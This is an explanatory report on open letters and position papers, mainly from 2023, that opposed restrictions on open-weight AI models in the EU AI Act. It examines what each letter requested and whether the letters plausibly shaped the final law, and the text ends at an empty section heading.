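# Open letters and joint statements against restrictions on open AI models, 2023 to 2026

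## What the letters oppose, and how their effect can be judged

Open-weight models are AI models whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Since April 2023, researchers, non-profit organisations, companies and investors have signed public letters asking lawmakers not to restrict such models. The first letters were about the European Union's AI Act. Later ones were about federal policy in the United States and two California measures (the safety bill SB 1047 and the AI Transparency Act), and in 2026 about limits that the US government might place on open weights. Several of these laws and policies ended up closer to what the signers wanted, but it is hard to tell whether the letters contributed, because companies, governments and campaign groups were pressing the same officials at the same time.

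### Open weights and open source

A trained language model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. Developers choose an architecture, which fixes the calculations that turn an input into an output, and training sets the weights used in those calculations. The weights hold whatever the model has learned. A company with a closed model keeps the file on its own servers and lets customers send requests to the model, but they usually see only the text that comes back. A company that releases the weights publishes the file. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) counts a model as open-weight only if its developers also provide the tokenizer (which cuts text into the units the model processes), a full account of the architecture, and enough code to run the model on any input and read the probabilities of all its possible outputs.

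Nobody can take back model weights once they are released. The developer can delete the download page, but other people will already have copies. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that there is no way to withdraw all the copies or ensure that they all receive a safety update. The developer of a closed model, by contrast, can patch it, watch for misuse and cut off a customer. People who download weights can also change them through further training, which costs a small fraction of the original training. Each modified version, or derivative, can spread and be changed again without the original developer knowing.

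Both sides argue from this fact. People who favour restrictions want checks before release, because afterwards it is too late. Their opponents reply that any duty continuing after release requires control the developer no longer has. The *International AI Safety Report* describes broad agreement that assessments should measure marginal risk, which is the risk a released model adds beyond what closed models and other existing tools already allow.

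"Open source AI" is a stricter label than "open weights", and a disputed one. Open weights means only that the trained model is published, while open source AI also calls for a free licence, code and information about the training data. *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*, a position paper signed by the research group EleutherAI and five other organisations, gives an example of why the data matters. The photo app Lensa, which ran on the image model Stable Diffusion, had produced sexualised pictures of women. A journalist could search the model's training data, which the non-profit LAION had made public, and find specific images that encouraged this behaviour. That search would have been impossible with the weights alone. People disagree about how much information about the data is enough, and *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*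 cites six different proposals for grading openness.

The dispute over what counts as "open source" has legal consequences. A law that exempts open source models may not cover a model with public weights but secret training data, or one whose licence forbids certain uses. A researcher at a European think tank, interviewed for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), said that industry had tried to weaken the AI Act by defining its open source exemption broadly.

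### The rules at issue

Signers have objected to four kinds of rule, which would reach an open release by different routes:

- Duties on all foundation models (large models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) would bind whoever publishes the weights, so that a volunteer project would owe the same audits and records as a large company.
- Liability for derivatives would make the original developer answer for what a stranger does with a modified copy.
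- Licence revocation would oblige the developer to withdraw a user's permission after a breach, although the user still has the file.
- A ban or limit on foreign models would fall on the people who download, host or build on them, since the developer may be out of the law's reach.

A signer can oppose one of these restrictions without opposing regulation in general. EleutherAI and its co-signers accepted that every foundation model on the market should meet basic requirements for transparency, data governance, documentation and risk assessment, but they wanted the heavier duties kept for commercial models or models above some threshold. Some proposals fit neither camp. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues for tiers, in which developers could release more capable models once they had demonstrated the models' safety, and would hold back or restrict those that posed a credible threat of misuse.

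### Statements, letters and position papers

The documents take three forms. In a mass-signature statement, individuals sign a short text, usually through a web form. The most famous AI example asked for a restriction. It was published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, and called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. It gathered over 50,000 signatures in less than two months, according to Struckman and Kupiec (2023), *Why They're Worried*. A letter from organisations has far fewer signatories, each a company, an institute or an association, and is usually addressed to particular officials. A position paper with proposed amendments deals with individual articles and clauses. The EleutherAI paper, which had six signatories, sorted each of the draft AI Act's duties for foundation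 models by whether it should bind everybody. Some documents combine these forms and are signed by both organisations and individuals.

Ranking these documents by number of signatures makes no sense. One signature may be a student's and another may be GitHub's. GitHub hosts the work of millions of developers, but they were never asked, so its signature does not show that they agree. Recruitment also differs, and the Future of Life Institute had collected hundreds of researchers' names by personal invitation weeks before anyone else could sign. A web form may also stay open long after the vote it was meant to influence.

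Counts of official comments have the same weakness. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 13,698 public comments on 40 US government proposals and requests for information about AI. After they removed very short submissions, near-identical campaign texts and some other files, 2,664 remained, and either figure could be reported as the number of comments.

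A long list of experts does not amount to scientific consensus either. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, argues that AI policy has no established process for reaching consensus. His model is the UN's climate panel, whose authors debate their differences over repeated meetings and record any remaining dissent. Researchers who disagree with an open letter do not sign it, so the letter does not record their dissent, and readers seldom learn how many declined.

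### Research on letters and lobbying

Signers do not always agree with what they sign. Struckman and Kupiec, two students at MIT, emailed 143 people, most of them among the earliest signers of the pause letter, received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 signers. Almost none of the signers had much hope of a pause when they signed. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line", and another signer had not read the whole text. Most wanted attention from developers, regulators or the public. The sample is small and limited to people who chose to reply, and the students wrote the paper for a course. They asked about motives and did not trace what regulators did next. Even so, the interviews are a good reason not to treat a signature as support for every demand in a letter.

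Scholars can study the influence of public comments more closely, because US agencies must consider the comments on a proposed rule, and scholars can then compare them with the final version. In a review of this research, Tran and colleagues report that mass comment campaigns have had little measurable influence on final rules. In a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency officials, respondents valued comments with data and technical recommendations. Other studies found that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, have disproportionate influence. Computer analyses of large collections of comments found at best weak links between what commenters requested and what the rules contained.

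The results from Tran and colleagues make it doubtful that businesses owe such influence to better evidence. At equal length, comments from universities, civil society groups and government bodies cited more than twice as many sources as comments from businesses. But Tran and colleagues measured what commenters supplied, not what agencies did with it, and they point out that industry has other routes to influence, including lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress. The findings apply only loosely to open letters, since no legislator is obliged to consider a letter. If they apply at all, a position paper with specific amendments should be more likely to affect the text than a long list of names.

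Lobbying is the main influence that any open letter has to compete with, or that may bring about what the letter asks for. The advocacy group Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (2026) counts more than 3,500 people who reported lobbying the US federal government on AI issues in 2025, a quarter of all federal lobbyists. Public Citizen's *One in Four Federal Lobbyists Now Work on AI* puts the growth in their number over three years at nearly 170%. Lobbying firms in Washington earned almost $130 million from AI work in 2025, with Microsoft, Meta and Google the biggest spenders, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. These totals cover everything from data centres to self-driving cars, and don't show how much of the lobbying concerned open weights, or which side it supported.

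Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that 66% of the meetings members of the European Parliament held on the AI Act in 2023 were with corporate interests, as were 86% of those held by senior European Commission officials. Meta, which was releasing open-weight models at the time, sent EU governments 134 pages of detailed changes. A company might also have privately proposed a clause that the signers of an open letter wanted.

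Lobbyists' methods are harder to count. Wei and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts in 17 sessions in early 2024, none of them with people then employed by a developer of general-purpose models. Experts named agenda-setting as an important channel of industry influence in 15 sessions and direct advocacy in 13. One of the agenda-setting arguments they described, that open source drives economic growth, could also appear in an open letter. Most interviewees nonetheless did not think that industry had already captured US AI policy, meaning that it had bent policy to private ends against the public interest.

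Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, looked for signs of capture in 100 news articles and marked 249 instances of 27 tactics. The most common justification was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16% of the articles. Their numbers depend heavily on which articles they read. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles that researchers had picked out and shared among themselves, but in only 3% of the 75 from a systematic search of Reuters coverage. Two readers independently marked exactly the same tactics in only 21 articles before they discussed their differences. Birhane and colleagues call the study descriptive and do not offer it as a measure of how much capture occurs. Still, the gap between 40% and 3% suggests that someone who relies on ordinary news reports will miss much of the lobbying around a letter.

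### Four checks for effect

A letter had an effect if a law or decision changed in the way its signers asked, and if no other cause explains the change equally well. Four checks help to decide whether both conditions hold.

One way to judge a letter's effect is to compare the draft law that preceded it with the adopted law and check whether the final text matches the letter's request. Loehr (2022), who used computer text analysis to study interest groups' influence on the AI Act in *Language at the Heart of Lobbying Dynamics*, describes the measurement of their success as heavily debated. The comparison is clearer when a letter proposes a specific clause, because a vague request such as "support open source" will match almost any friendly wording. A match also doesn't prove that the letter influenced the law. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter, whom Tran and colleagues cite, makes the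 same point about regulatory capture, arguing that a rule may suit one group without that group having captured the regulator.

The change must also have come after the letter. The date of the final vote can be misleading, because officials may have drafted the change long before. The stage of policymaking matters too. *Influence of lobbying in EU policy process phases* (2025) divides EU policymaking into six stages and argues that the influence of lobbies rises and falls between them.

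If officials cited the letter when they explained the change, that is useful evidence of its effect, but weaker than it looks. Tran and colleagues summarise a study of 854 federal rules in which Love found that about two thirds of agencies' citations to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Love's explanation is that agencies cite comments, including many they reject, to build a record that will stand up in court. The lack of a citation also proves little, since a legislator's staff can borrow an idea without crediting it.

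It is hardest to check whether another cause explains the change equally well. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) lists several influences on the AI Act: the French president Emmanuel Macron, who lobbied for exemptions that would help the French company Mistral; the large technology companies; and LAION. Even people close to a letter cannot know what would have happened without it. Peter Reiner, who signed the pause letter, told Struckman and Kupiec that he thought companies had slowed down, but that it was impossible to know whether they would otherwise have rushed even faster.

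An invented case shows how the checks work together. A state legislature is considering a bill that would require the developer of every large AI model to carry $5 million of insurance. On 1 March, 600 researchers publish a letter asking it to exempt open-weight models. On 20 March, a committee exempts all developers with yearly revenue below $10 million, and the bill passes in that form. This only partly matches the request, because it exempts a volunteer project but not a large company that releases weights. A reporter later obtains a draft of the exemption from 18 February, before the letter was published. The committee's chair mentioned the letter at a hearing, but also mentioned a submission from the state's small-business association, which had asked for exactly this revenue limit in January. The signers got part of what they wanted, but the association's submission is a better explanation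 for the exemption than their letter. The letter would be the best explanation available if the committee had instead exempted models "with publicly downloadable weights", no earlier draft had contained those words, and nobody else had asked for anything similar.

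## The 2023 letters to EU lawmakers on the AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 to regulate uses of AI, with the heaviest duties for high-risk systems such as tools for detecting cancer. Someone who only published a model had no duties under the proposal. The duties fell on the company that built the model into a high-risk system. In 2023 the European Parliament amended the proposal to give developers of foundation models their own duties, and it excluded those models from its new exemption for open source software. Opponents objected in a letter from the German non-profit LAION in April, a position paper from six organisations in July and a second LAION letter in September. LAION signed all three, although they asked for quite different things.

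### The Parliament's draft

An EU law needs the agreement of the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments. Each adopts its own version of the Commission's proposal, and the three institutions then settle the final text in closed negotiations called trilogues. The Parliament adopted its version of the AI Act on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023).

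The European Parliament's definition of a foundation model had no minimum size or computing power. EleutherAI and its co-signers estimated that several hundred openly available models already met it.

Under Article 28b, the provider of such a model had to do seven things before placing it on the market or putting it into service:

- identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and document the risks that remained
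- use only datasets subject to data governance, including checks for unsuitable sources and bias
- reach appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability, safety and cybersecurity, and test for them
- reduce energy use, and build in the means to measure and log the consumption of energy and resources
- write technical documentation and instructions for companies building on the model
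- set up a quality management system
- register the model in an EU database

The provider also had to keep the technical documentation available to national authorities for ten years. Providers of generative AI had to tell users they were dealing with a machine, build in safeguards against illegal output, and publish a summary of the copyrighted material in the training data. Article 28b expressly covered models released under free and open source licences.

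The Parliament explained its reasoning in the draft's recitals, the preamble that guides interpretation but is not itself binding. A company that builds a product on someone else's foundation model has no control over how that model was developed, so the Parliament wanted the original developer to carry a fair share of the responsibility. It added that these duties did not make foundation models high-risk systems.

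Article 2(5e) exempted free and open source AI components from the whole Act, unless a provider marketed them or put them into service as part of a high-risk system, a prohibited one, or one with transparency duties. It ended, "This exemption shall not apply to foundation models as defined in Art 3." That exclusion fits the Parliament's reasoning, because a free licence lets a downstream company use and change a model but does not give it information about the training data or the developer's tests.

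It was unclear, though, how far the exclusion reached. Article 28b applied only to models placed on the market or put into service, and under Recital 12b, posting open source components in an open repository counted as neither. A hobbyist who uploaded a foundation model for free might therefore have had no obligations under the article. But the Parliament had not defined "component", and a recital is weak protection against an article that explicitly names open source licences. Recital 12b also described commercial activity broadly enough to include charging for technical support. *Open-source provisions for large models in the AI Act* (Law and Krier, 2023) concluded from this wording that the draft would probably place significant liabilities on some providers of open models.

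Before the vote, in Open Future's *Open source community letter to the rapporteurs* (2023), dated 14 April, eight organisations asked the members of the Parliament in charge of the bill to delete the sentence that excluded general purpose models from the exemption. They accepted that the Act's rules should apply to commercial and high-risk uses of open models, and wanted to exempt only non-commercial development. The committees then adopted a report with 771 amendments and kept the exclusion. Open Future's *Joint IMCO LIBE report adopted in committee* noted that open models would have to meet the same obligations as all others.

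### LAION's letter of 28 April 2023

LAION, a member of that coalition, sent its own letter two weeks later, in more general terms. Hahn reported in *Top researchers on the AI Act*, an article for the German news site Heise, that the letter went to about nine members of the Parliament. It came late, because news that the Parliament had agreed on its position was already out, according to Open Future's *Concerns Over the Impact of the AI Act on Open-Source R&D* (2023).

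Two organisations and 27 named people supported LAION's *An Open Letter to the European Parliament*. The organisations were ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, and the German AI Association, which represents more than 400 companies. Twenty of the 27 individuals were professors, six of them at RWTH Aachen University. The best known were Jürgen Schmidhuber and Sepp Hochreiter, who invented an influential type of neural network called the LSTM. Robin Rombach, a co-developer of Stable Diffusion, also signed. Jörg Bienert headed the German AI Association, Bernhard Schölkopf chaired ELLIS, and Jenia Jitsev was LAION's scientific director, so some interests were represented more than once.

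LAION made four arguments for open source AI. Researchers and authorities can audit an open model and find its risks. Small and medium-sized companies can build on it without depending on a few large firms. Organisations such as hospitals and ministries can adapt it on their own machines without sending private data to a supplier. Europe would also keep some control over a technology it would otherwise have to buy from abroad, a dependence that would perhaps pass a "point-of-no-return". LAION gave no data for any of these claims. The sovereignty argument reappeared in Mozilla's *Harnessing open source AI to advance digital sovereignty* (2025), whose signatories include LAION, the German AI Association and four of the other organisations behind the July 2023 paper.

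The letter ended with three requests:

1. The Act should make it reasonably possible for open source research and development to comply, and "where appropriate" should exempt open source models from rules meant for closed models that companies offer as a service.
2. Duties on foundation models should be proportional to their actual risk, and the Parliament should reconsider its definition of "general purpose AI".
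3. The EU should build large public supercomputing facilities for AI research.

LAION did not specify which duties should be removed, and the phrase "where appropriate" left that choice to lawmakers. Its letter cited no article of the draft. It did use "open source" in the strict sense, which includes the data and the training code.

The second request opposed rules that would "treat all foundation models as high-risk". The June text said its duties for foundation models stopped short of this, but that may not have been a concession to LAION. The coalition's letter of 14 April had already quoted a clause about general purpose models "as described in Art 28b", so the Parliament had given these models their own article before LAION wrote. On the definition, Jitsev told Hahn that many existing image analysis and language modelling systems counted as general purpose. Christoph Schuhmann, a co-founder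 of LAION, traced the category to lobbying by Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which had published the pause letter a month earlier.

The supercomputers were the most concrete item but the least suited to the AI Act, which set rules for products and did not allocate spending. Schuhmann told Hahn that a machine with 25,000 graphics processors, roughly the number outsiders thought GPT-4 had needed, would cost about €2 billion. He thought Europe should aim for 100,000 processors.

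### The July position paper

The position paper of 26 July, by contrast, went through the Parliament's text clause by clause. Six organisations signed it, all from the April coalition: the companies GitHub and Hugging Face, and the non-profits Creative Commons, EleutherAI, LAION and Open Future, a think tank. GitHub's *How to get AI regulation right for open source* recounts that the company's chief executive, Thomas Dohmke, had also told policymakers in Brussels that developers needed an exemption. GitHub then hosted nearly 1.8 million machine learning projects and Hugging Face over 250,000 models, so a rule that treated uploading as marketing would have affected both companies' main business.

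The six argued from precedent. The EU was then negotiating two other laws, the Cyber Resilience Act and the Product Liability Directive, and the drafts of both exempted open source software that nobody supplied commercially. A manufacturer that put free code into a product would answer for the product. The signatories wanted the same division of labour for AI, and made five requests:

1. Define "AI component".
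2. Make it clear that developing open source components together, or posting them in public repositories, does not bring developers under the Act.
3. Keep the Parliament's proposed AI Office and have it work with open source developers.
4. Let researchers do limited testing in real-world conditions. Article 2(5d) exempted research but not such testing, and the signatories feared that this would stop developers from putting up public demos, which outsiders use to look for faults.
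5. Split the duties in Article 28b into two tiers.

The lower tier would apply to every foundation model on the market or in service. It covered risk assessment, data governance, technical documentation and all the extra duties for generative AI, including the copyright summary. The upper tier would apply only to models that a company deployed commercially or that exceeded a threshold set by the AI Office. It covered the remaining duties, which concerned performance and safety levels, energy, quality management, registration and keeping records for ten years.

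Open Future, which signed alongside EleutherAI, stressed that the paper "explicitly does not propose" a full exemption for open source foundation models. Creative Commons, another partner of EleutherAI, conceded that open source AI can make harmful uses available to more people. The coalition had changed its position since April, when it wanted non-commercial models left out of the Act unless their use was high-risk, banned or subject to transparency rules. It probably did so because the Parliament had since voted and the trilogue would start from the Parliament's text.

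The concession was smaller than it sounds. The lower tier applied to models on the market or in service, and under the second request, uploading a model to a repository would count as neither. If a foundation model is a "component", its developers could publish the weights on Hugging Face and have no obligations. The final Act went further than the paper on one point by excusing most open models from documentation duties that the six had been willing to accept (European Commission's *Article 53*).

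### Four practical objections to Article 28b

The signatories said that volunteer projects could not meet four of the duties, though only some of the difficulties come from relying on volunteers.

The six called quality management the biggest obstacle. A quality management system is a set of written procedures and responsibilities by which an organisation checks its own work. They said that it typically requires dedicated staff who know both the law and the technology, and a volunteer project has no money for such staff. A company that publishes weights could hire them. They also said that a quality system needs a final product to set the standard, whereas an open foundation model is a research artefact that others will adapt for purposes not yet chosen. This second objection applies to any base model, whoever trained it. The Parliament had, however, allowed providers "to experiment" in how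 they met the duty.

The objection to outside auditors was mostly about money. Article 28b required providers to show that they had dealt with risks by appropriate methods, "such as with the involvement of independent experts". The six feared that authorities would read this as an order to hire specialists, although "such as" suggests an example. The cost would burden a small start-up as much as a volunteer group, but Meta would hardly notice it. The six also argued that outsiders can examine an open model anyway, which is true whether a large company or a hobbyist released it. But this shows only that experts can examine the model, and the draft required evidence that someone had done so. However, the paper left this duty in the lower tier, so its own amendments would not have removed the problem.

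A developer's ability to log energy use depends on who owns the computers. EleutherAI said that it trains on rented hardware, like almost everyone who does large-scale AI research, and that cloud providers treat some of the energy data as proprietary. A commercial developer of closed models that rents its hardware has the same difficulty. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023), in *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?*, used public information to score ten providers against 12 of the Parliament's requirements. Energy was among the four areas of weakest compliance, according to DailyAI's *Stanford study tests foundational AI model compliance against the EU AI Act*. Moving the duty to the upper tier would have exempted the volunteers but would not have helped commercial developers that rent hardware. Requiring cloud providers to hand over the data would have been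 a better remedy, but the paper did not propose it. The draft did postpone the energy obligation until technical standards existed.

Of the four, the ten-year records are most clearly a problem for volunteers. Somebody has to keep the files and answer the authorities, and an informal group may dissolve long before the ten years are up. EleutherAI was a loose group of volunteers for nearly three years before it became a legal entity. Once a group has a legal entity, storing the documents costs little.

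The staffing and record-keeping objections support relief for informal groups and small non-profits, but not an exemption for a large company just because it publishes its weights. The two-tier proposal would not have exempted such a company if it deployed the model commercially.

EleutherAI also complained about the draft's effect on research. Its Pythia project had released 16 language models, with 154 saved stages of training for each, so that scientists could study how a model's abilities develop. EleutherAI feared that every stage would count as a separate model and that it would have to document and test more than 5,000 models individually. (Sixteen times 154 is 2,464, so the figure must include other variants.) This was an interpretation of the draft, whose definition did not mention partly trained versions, and not something the Parliament had decided. EleutherAI promised to comply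 with the final law as well as it could and to publish what compliance cost.

The scores from Bommasani and colleagues show that open projects could do well on some of the duties. BLOOM, a language model that more than 1,200 researchers helped build in the BigScience project, came first with 36 points out of 48, and EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX was second with 29, as The Decoder's *No foundational LLM currently complies with EU AI Act* reported. Anthropic got 7. Open models did better on transparency and closed ones on risk mitigation, according to Axios' *Today's AI models flunk EU's draft rules, study finds* (2023). These results support the signatories' claim that open projects can manage documentation duties. But the researchers did not score quality management or the ten-year records, the worst of the alleged obstacles, because they thought these were too ill-defined or too early to assess.

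### LAION's letter of 21 September 2023

Eight weeks after accepting baseline duties for foundation models, LAION wrote to the Parliament again and asked lawmakers to focus on applications. The nine members of the ELLIS board, Yann LeCun and 20 other people supported LAION's *Recommendations to the EU Parliament regarding the EU AI Act*. About half of the 20 were professors or senior researchers, three were doctoral students, and several belonged to LAION. A few came from business, including David Ha of the start-up Sakana AI. Ten of the 27 individuals who signed in April signed again. The German AI Association did not, and no other trade body or company signed.

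LeCun, the most prominent newcomer, was chief AI scientist at Meta, which was publishing open-weight models and lobbying EU governments on the Act. In June he had signed a separate letter against the Parliament's draft, along with executives from several European companies, according to a wire story in the Lincoln Daily News.

LAION repeated its claims about security, innovation and sovereignty and added new ones. It argued that open models let other scientists reproduce experiments and so check what the makers say about them. It also argued that publishing models saves energy because fewer laboratories have to train the same thing again. Since many foundation models learn from public data, LAION saw a "moral imperative" to keep them open.

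LAION's requests had changed more than its arguments. It no longer asked for public supercomputers. It now wanted the law to favour open models over closed ones, and to encourage companies to publish their foundation models while keeping the rights to versions tuned for particular industries. It named only business strategies in which a company gives away a basic product and sells extras, and no subsidy or tax break. It wrote that regulation should focus "primarily on the actual applications" and not on open source foundation models themselves. The word "primarily" left some room for duties on models, but the closing paragraph left less, because it called for rules on the use of AI technology and not on "AI Algorithms". LAION's *Towards a Transparent AI Future* (2023), which announced the letter, also asked for rules on applications and not on "the foundational technology".

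Suppose a university group releases a language model in a way that counts as putting it into service, and a small company uses the model to build a tool that ranks job applicants, which is a high-risk use. Under the Parliament's draft, the company would have had to meet the rules for high-risk systems, and the university group would have had to meet all of Article 28b. Under the July paper, the group would have had to assess the model's risks, check its data and write documentation, but it would have needed a quality management system only if the model passed the threshold. If lawmakers had followed the September letter in full, only the company would have had duties. Under the April letter, their duties would have depended on what the Parliament found "appropriate".

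LAION never explained how its July and September positions fit together, and lawmakers could have read them as either accepting or rejecting risk assessments for open models. LAION may have signed the paper as a compromise with its partners and used its own letter to ask for what it preferred.

### Replies from those who wanted foundation models covered

Open Future had answered LAION's first letter within days. Writing for the think tank on 2 May, Zuzanna Warso agreed that the law should protect and encourage open source development. But she argued that foundation models carry risks that measures at the application level cannot fully address, so safeguards have to start during research and development. She also warned of loopholes that malicious actors could exploit. Her safeguards would have built on existing practices in open projects, such as letting anyone inspect their components, but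 she left the details to later talks between developers, regulators and the people affected. Twelve weeks later, Open Future and LAION both signed the July paper, which included baseline duties for developers.

A larger group opposed any exemption for the original developers of general purpose AI. Mozilla Foundation's *AI experts say GPAI poses serious risk* announced a policy brief by eight authors, including Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute and Timnit Gebru of the Distributed AI Research Institute, with 57 institutional and individual signatories. They wanted the Act to regulate such systems throughout their life cycle, which on its face would have included developers who publish their weights. One of the eight, Irene Solaiman, worked at Hugging Face, which signed the July paper. The two positions were partly compatible, because the July paper also assigned duties to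 original developers.

*Europe's imperative to shape a safe AI future*, from the Centre for Future Generations, points out another drawback of regulating only applications. The rules would fall mainly on everyday uses and smaller businesses, while the few large companies able to build the most powerful models would regulate themselves. This is a strong objection for closed models, since the company with the recruitment tool would be responsible for a model it could not examine. LAION could reply that the company can examine an open model, but that is true only if the developers also publish their data and test results. The September letter would have encouraged developers to be open without requiring them to document anything.

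Law and Krier, who both worked at Google DeepMind, took a position between the two sides. They thought that the draft covered too much and that developers should be free to release the open models that existed then. But they expected later models to pose biosecurity or cybersecurity risks, and wanted regulators to start building the capacity to test for dangerous capabilities before such models came out. If a model showed alarming capabilities, they thought its release should be reconsidered. Regulation would then have depended on what a model can do rather than who made it. Their employer sold access to closed models and so had an interest in how open models were regulated, although the proposal would not have restricted any that already existed.

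By November, keeping foundation models out of the binding rules had much more powerful supporters than LAION. On 18 November, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint document calling for a code of conduct instead, as Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reported. The Parliament rejected the proposal, and its negotiators called off a meeting planned for the following Monday, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023).

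## What the final AI Act gave open models

The Parliament and the Council reached a provisional deal on the AI Act on 9 December 2023, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to *Perspectives for Open Source AI* (2026). The adopted text, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, replaces "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model" and puts duties on everyone who places such a model on the EU market. It exempts most open models from the documentation duties. This is less than LAION wanted in September 2023, when it asked lawmakers to regulate applications rather than open models.

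### The five requests and the adopted text

The July 2023 position paper is the easiest of the 2023 documents to check against the final Act, because its six signatories named the clauses they wanted to change. They won some concession on every request, though often not quite the one they had asked for.

| Request | Outcome | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| Define "AI component" | Partly granted | Recital 103 lists what open source components cover, including general-purpose models. The binding articles contain no definition. |
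| Keep joint development and uploads to public repositories outside the Act | Partly granted | Article 2(12) exempts open source AI systems, with exceptions. Article 25(4) and Recital 89 free open source tools and components from duties towards companies that build on them, but not general-purpose models. |
| Keep the AI Office and have it work with open source developers | Partly granted | Articles 64 and 88 give the Commission an AI Office that supervises general-purpose models. Open source developers have no special role in it. |
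| Let researchers do limited testing in real-world conditions | Partly granted | Article 2(6) exempts systems and models built and used only for research. Article 2(8) exempts testing before release, but not in real-world conditions. |
| Split the duties for foundation models into two tiers | Granted, with different contents | Articles 51, 53 and 55 create the tiers. Articles 53(2) and 54(6) exempt open models from part of the lower one. |

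The six got less on repositories than the Parliament had offered. Under Recital 12b of the Parliament's draft, posting open source components in a public repository did not count as placing them on the market. Under the adopted wording, which the European Commission's *Recital 103* reproduces, posting them does not "in itself" count as monetisation. This protects developers less, because they have no duties under these articles for a model that is not on the market but at least two for a free model that is. The European Commission's *General FAQ* includes downloads among the ways of placing a model on the market, so a developer can hardly rely on the repository alone for protection.

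The exemption in Article 2(12) is also narrower than it looks. The Act does not apply to AI systems released under free licences unless they are high-risk, prohibited or subject to transparency duties, as chatbots are. inno3's *Open Source and AI* calls the exemption "largely formal".

In the final Article 2, reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 2 Scope*, negotiators kept both the Council's exemption for systems built for research, which the six had praised, and the Parliament's sentence excluding real-world tests from exemption, which they had opposed. A demo that serves only research is probably exempt, but one that also helps prepare a product may not be. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (Wernick and Meding, 2025) argues that the Act's obligations could reach researchers in many more cases than they assume.

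The Act's two tiers are the closest match. The lower tier has four main duties: technical documentation for the authorities, documentation for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. Article 53(2) exempts open models from both documentation duties, and Article 54(6) exempts their non-EU developers from appointing a representative in the EU. The upper tier covers models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable general-purpose models, and gives open models no exemptions.

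The six would have put every commercially deployed model in the upper tier. Lawmakers instead set a threshold in Article 51, which the Commission can adjust, and kept ordinary commercial models below it. They also required risk assessment only for upper-tier models, although the six had accepted it for every model on the market.

For models below the threshold, the final Act largely resolved the four practical objections that the six had made to Article 28b. It does not require a quality management system for general-purpose models. Developers who must document energy use may estimate it if they do not know it, which addresses the complaint about rented hardware. The ten-year record-keeping duty now falls on the EU representative described in Article 54, whom developers of most open models need not appoint. Models below the threshold also no longer need the risk assessment that the six feared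 would have to involve outside auditors.

### What explains the exemptions

Some of these provisions predate LAION's letter of 28 April 2023, so the letter cannot have caused them. The Council's position, adopted in December 2022, already included the research exemption that the six later praised. The Parliament's exemption for open source components existed by 14 April 2023, when LAION's coalition asked for general-purpose models to be included. Article 25(4) still leaves those models out.

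The text that the Parliament adopted in June 2023 contained neither the two tiers nor the documentation exemption for open models, so negotiators must have added both afterwards, when they could have read all the letters.

The July paper could plausibly have influenced the tiers. It specifically called for them, and Open Future had described it as input for the trilogue. But Law and Krier had also wanted rules that depended on a model's capabilities, and by October 2023 Spain, which then chaired the Council, was steering the talks towards a tiered system. A government that wanted to spare smaller European developers but keep some control over the largest models could have arrived at two tiers without reading the paper.

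The paper is harder to credit with the exemption in Article 53(2). Its signatories, including EleutherAI, had put technical documentation in the lower tier of obligations, which applied to everyone, and had called detailed documentation "necessary for any successful open source project". They are therefore unlikely to have persuaded lawmakers to drop that requirement for open models. LAION had asked in April for open source models to be exempt "where appropriate", but that request is consistent with almost any exemption, including Article 53(2).

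Business executives had asked for broader relief, covering closed and open models alike. In a letter of 30 June 2023, more than 150 of them, from companies including Siemens, Renault, Heineken and Airbus, objected that the Parliament's draft would regulate foundation models heavily whatever their use. They predicted that compliance costs and liability risks would drive companies and investors out of Europe. They wanted the law to state broad principles and leave the details to an expert body. The executives got part of what they wanted when lawmakers dropped several duties for ordinary models. Their letter may well have influenced that lighter lower tier, but probably not the exemption that depends on a model's licence.

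The same is true of the November 2023 paper by France, Germany and Italy. The three governments proposed a code of conduct under which developers would publish model cards, which describe what a model can do and where it fails. The final Act kept binding duties, but Article 53(4) lets developers use codes of practice to show that they comply. No open letter carried comparable weight, because the three governments needed only one more to block the Act. Blocking an EU law takes at least four member states with more than 35% of the EU's population, and these three already had well over that share.

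Among the companies, the French start-up Mistral had the clearest interest in a rule tied to the licence. It had released its first model under a free licence in September 2023, and President Macron was lobbying on its behalf. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised Mistral, had signed the executives' letter. The German start-up Aleph Alpha also lobbied for lighter rules, but it sold mainly closed models and stood to gain little from Article 53(2).

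The French government's bargaining power and Mistral's business model together explain the documentation exemption better than the letters do. This is an inference from who had an interest in the exemption and who had influence. LAION, GitHub or Hugging Face may still have made the idea of an open source exemption familiar to the drafters.

The official explanation does not show whether the open letters influenced the final text. Recital 102 gives two reasons: open models can contribute to research, innovation and economic growth, and publishing the weights, architecture and usage information already provides a high level of transparency. LAION had used similar arguments. But the Parliament's draft of June 2023 already contained the argument about innovation and growth, supported by Commission research on open source software, so its presence in the final recitals is not evidence that it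 came from a letter.

### What counts as open source

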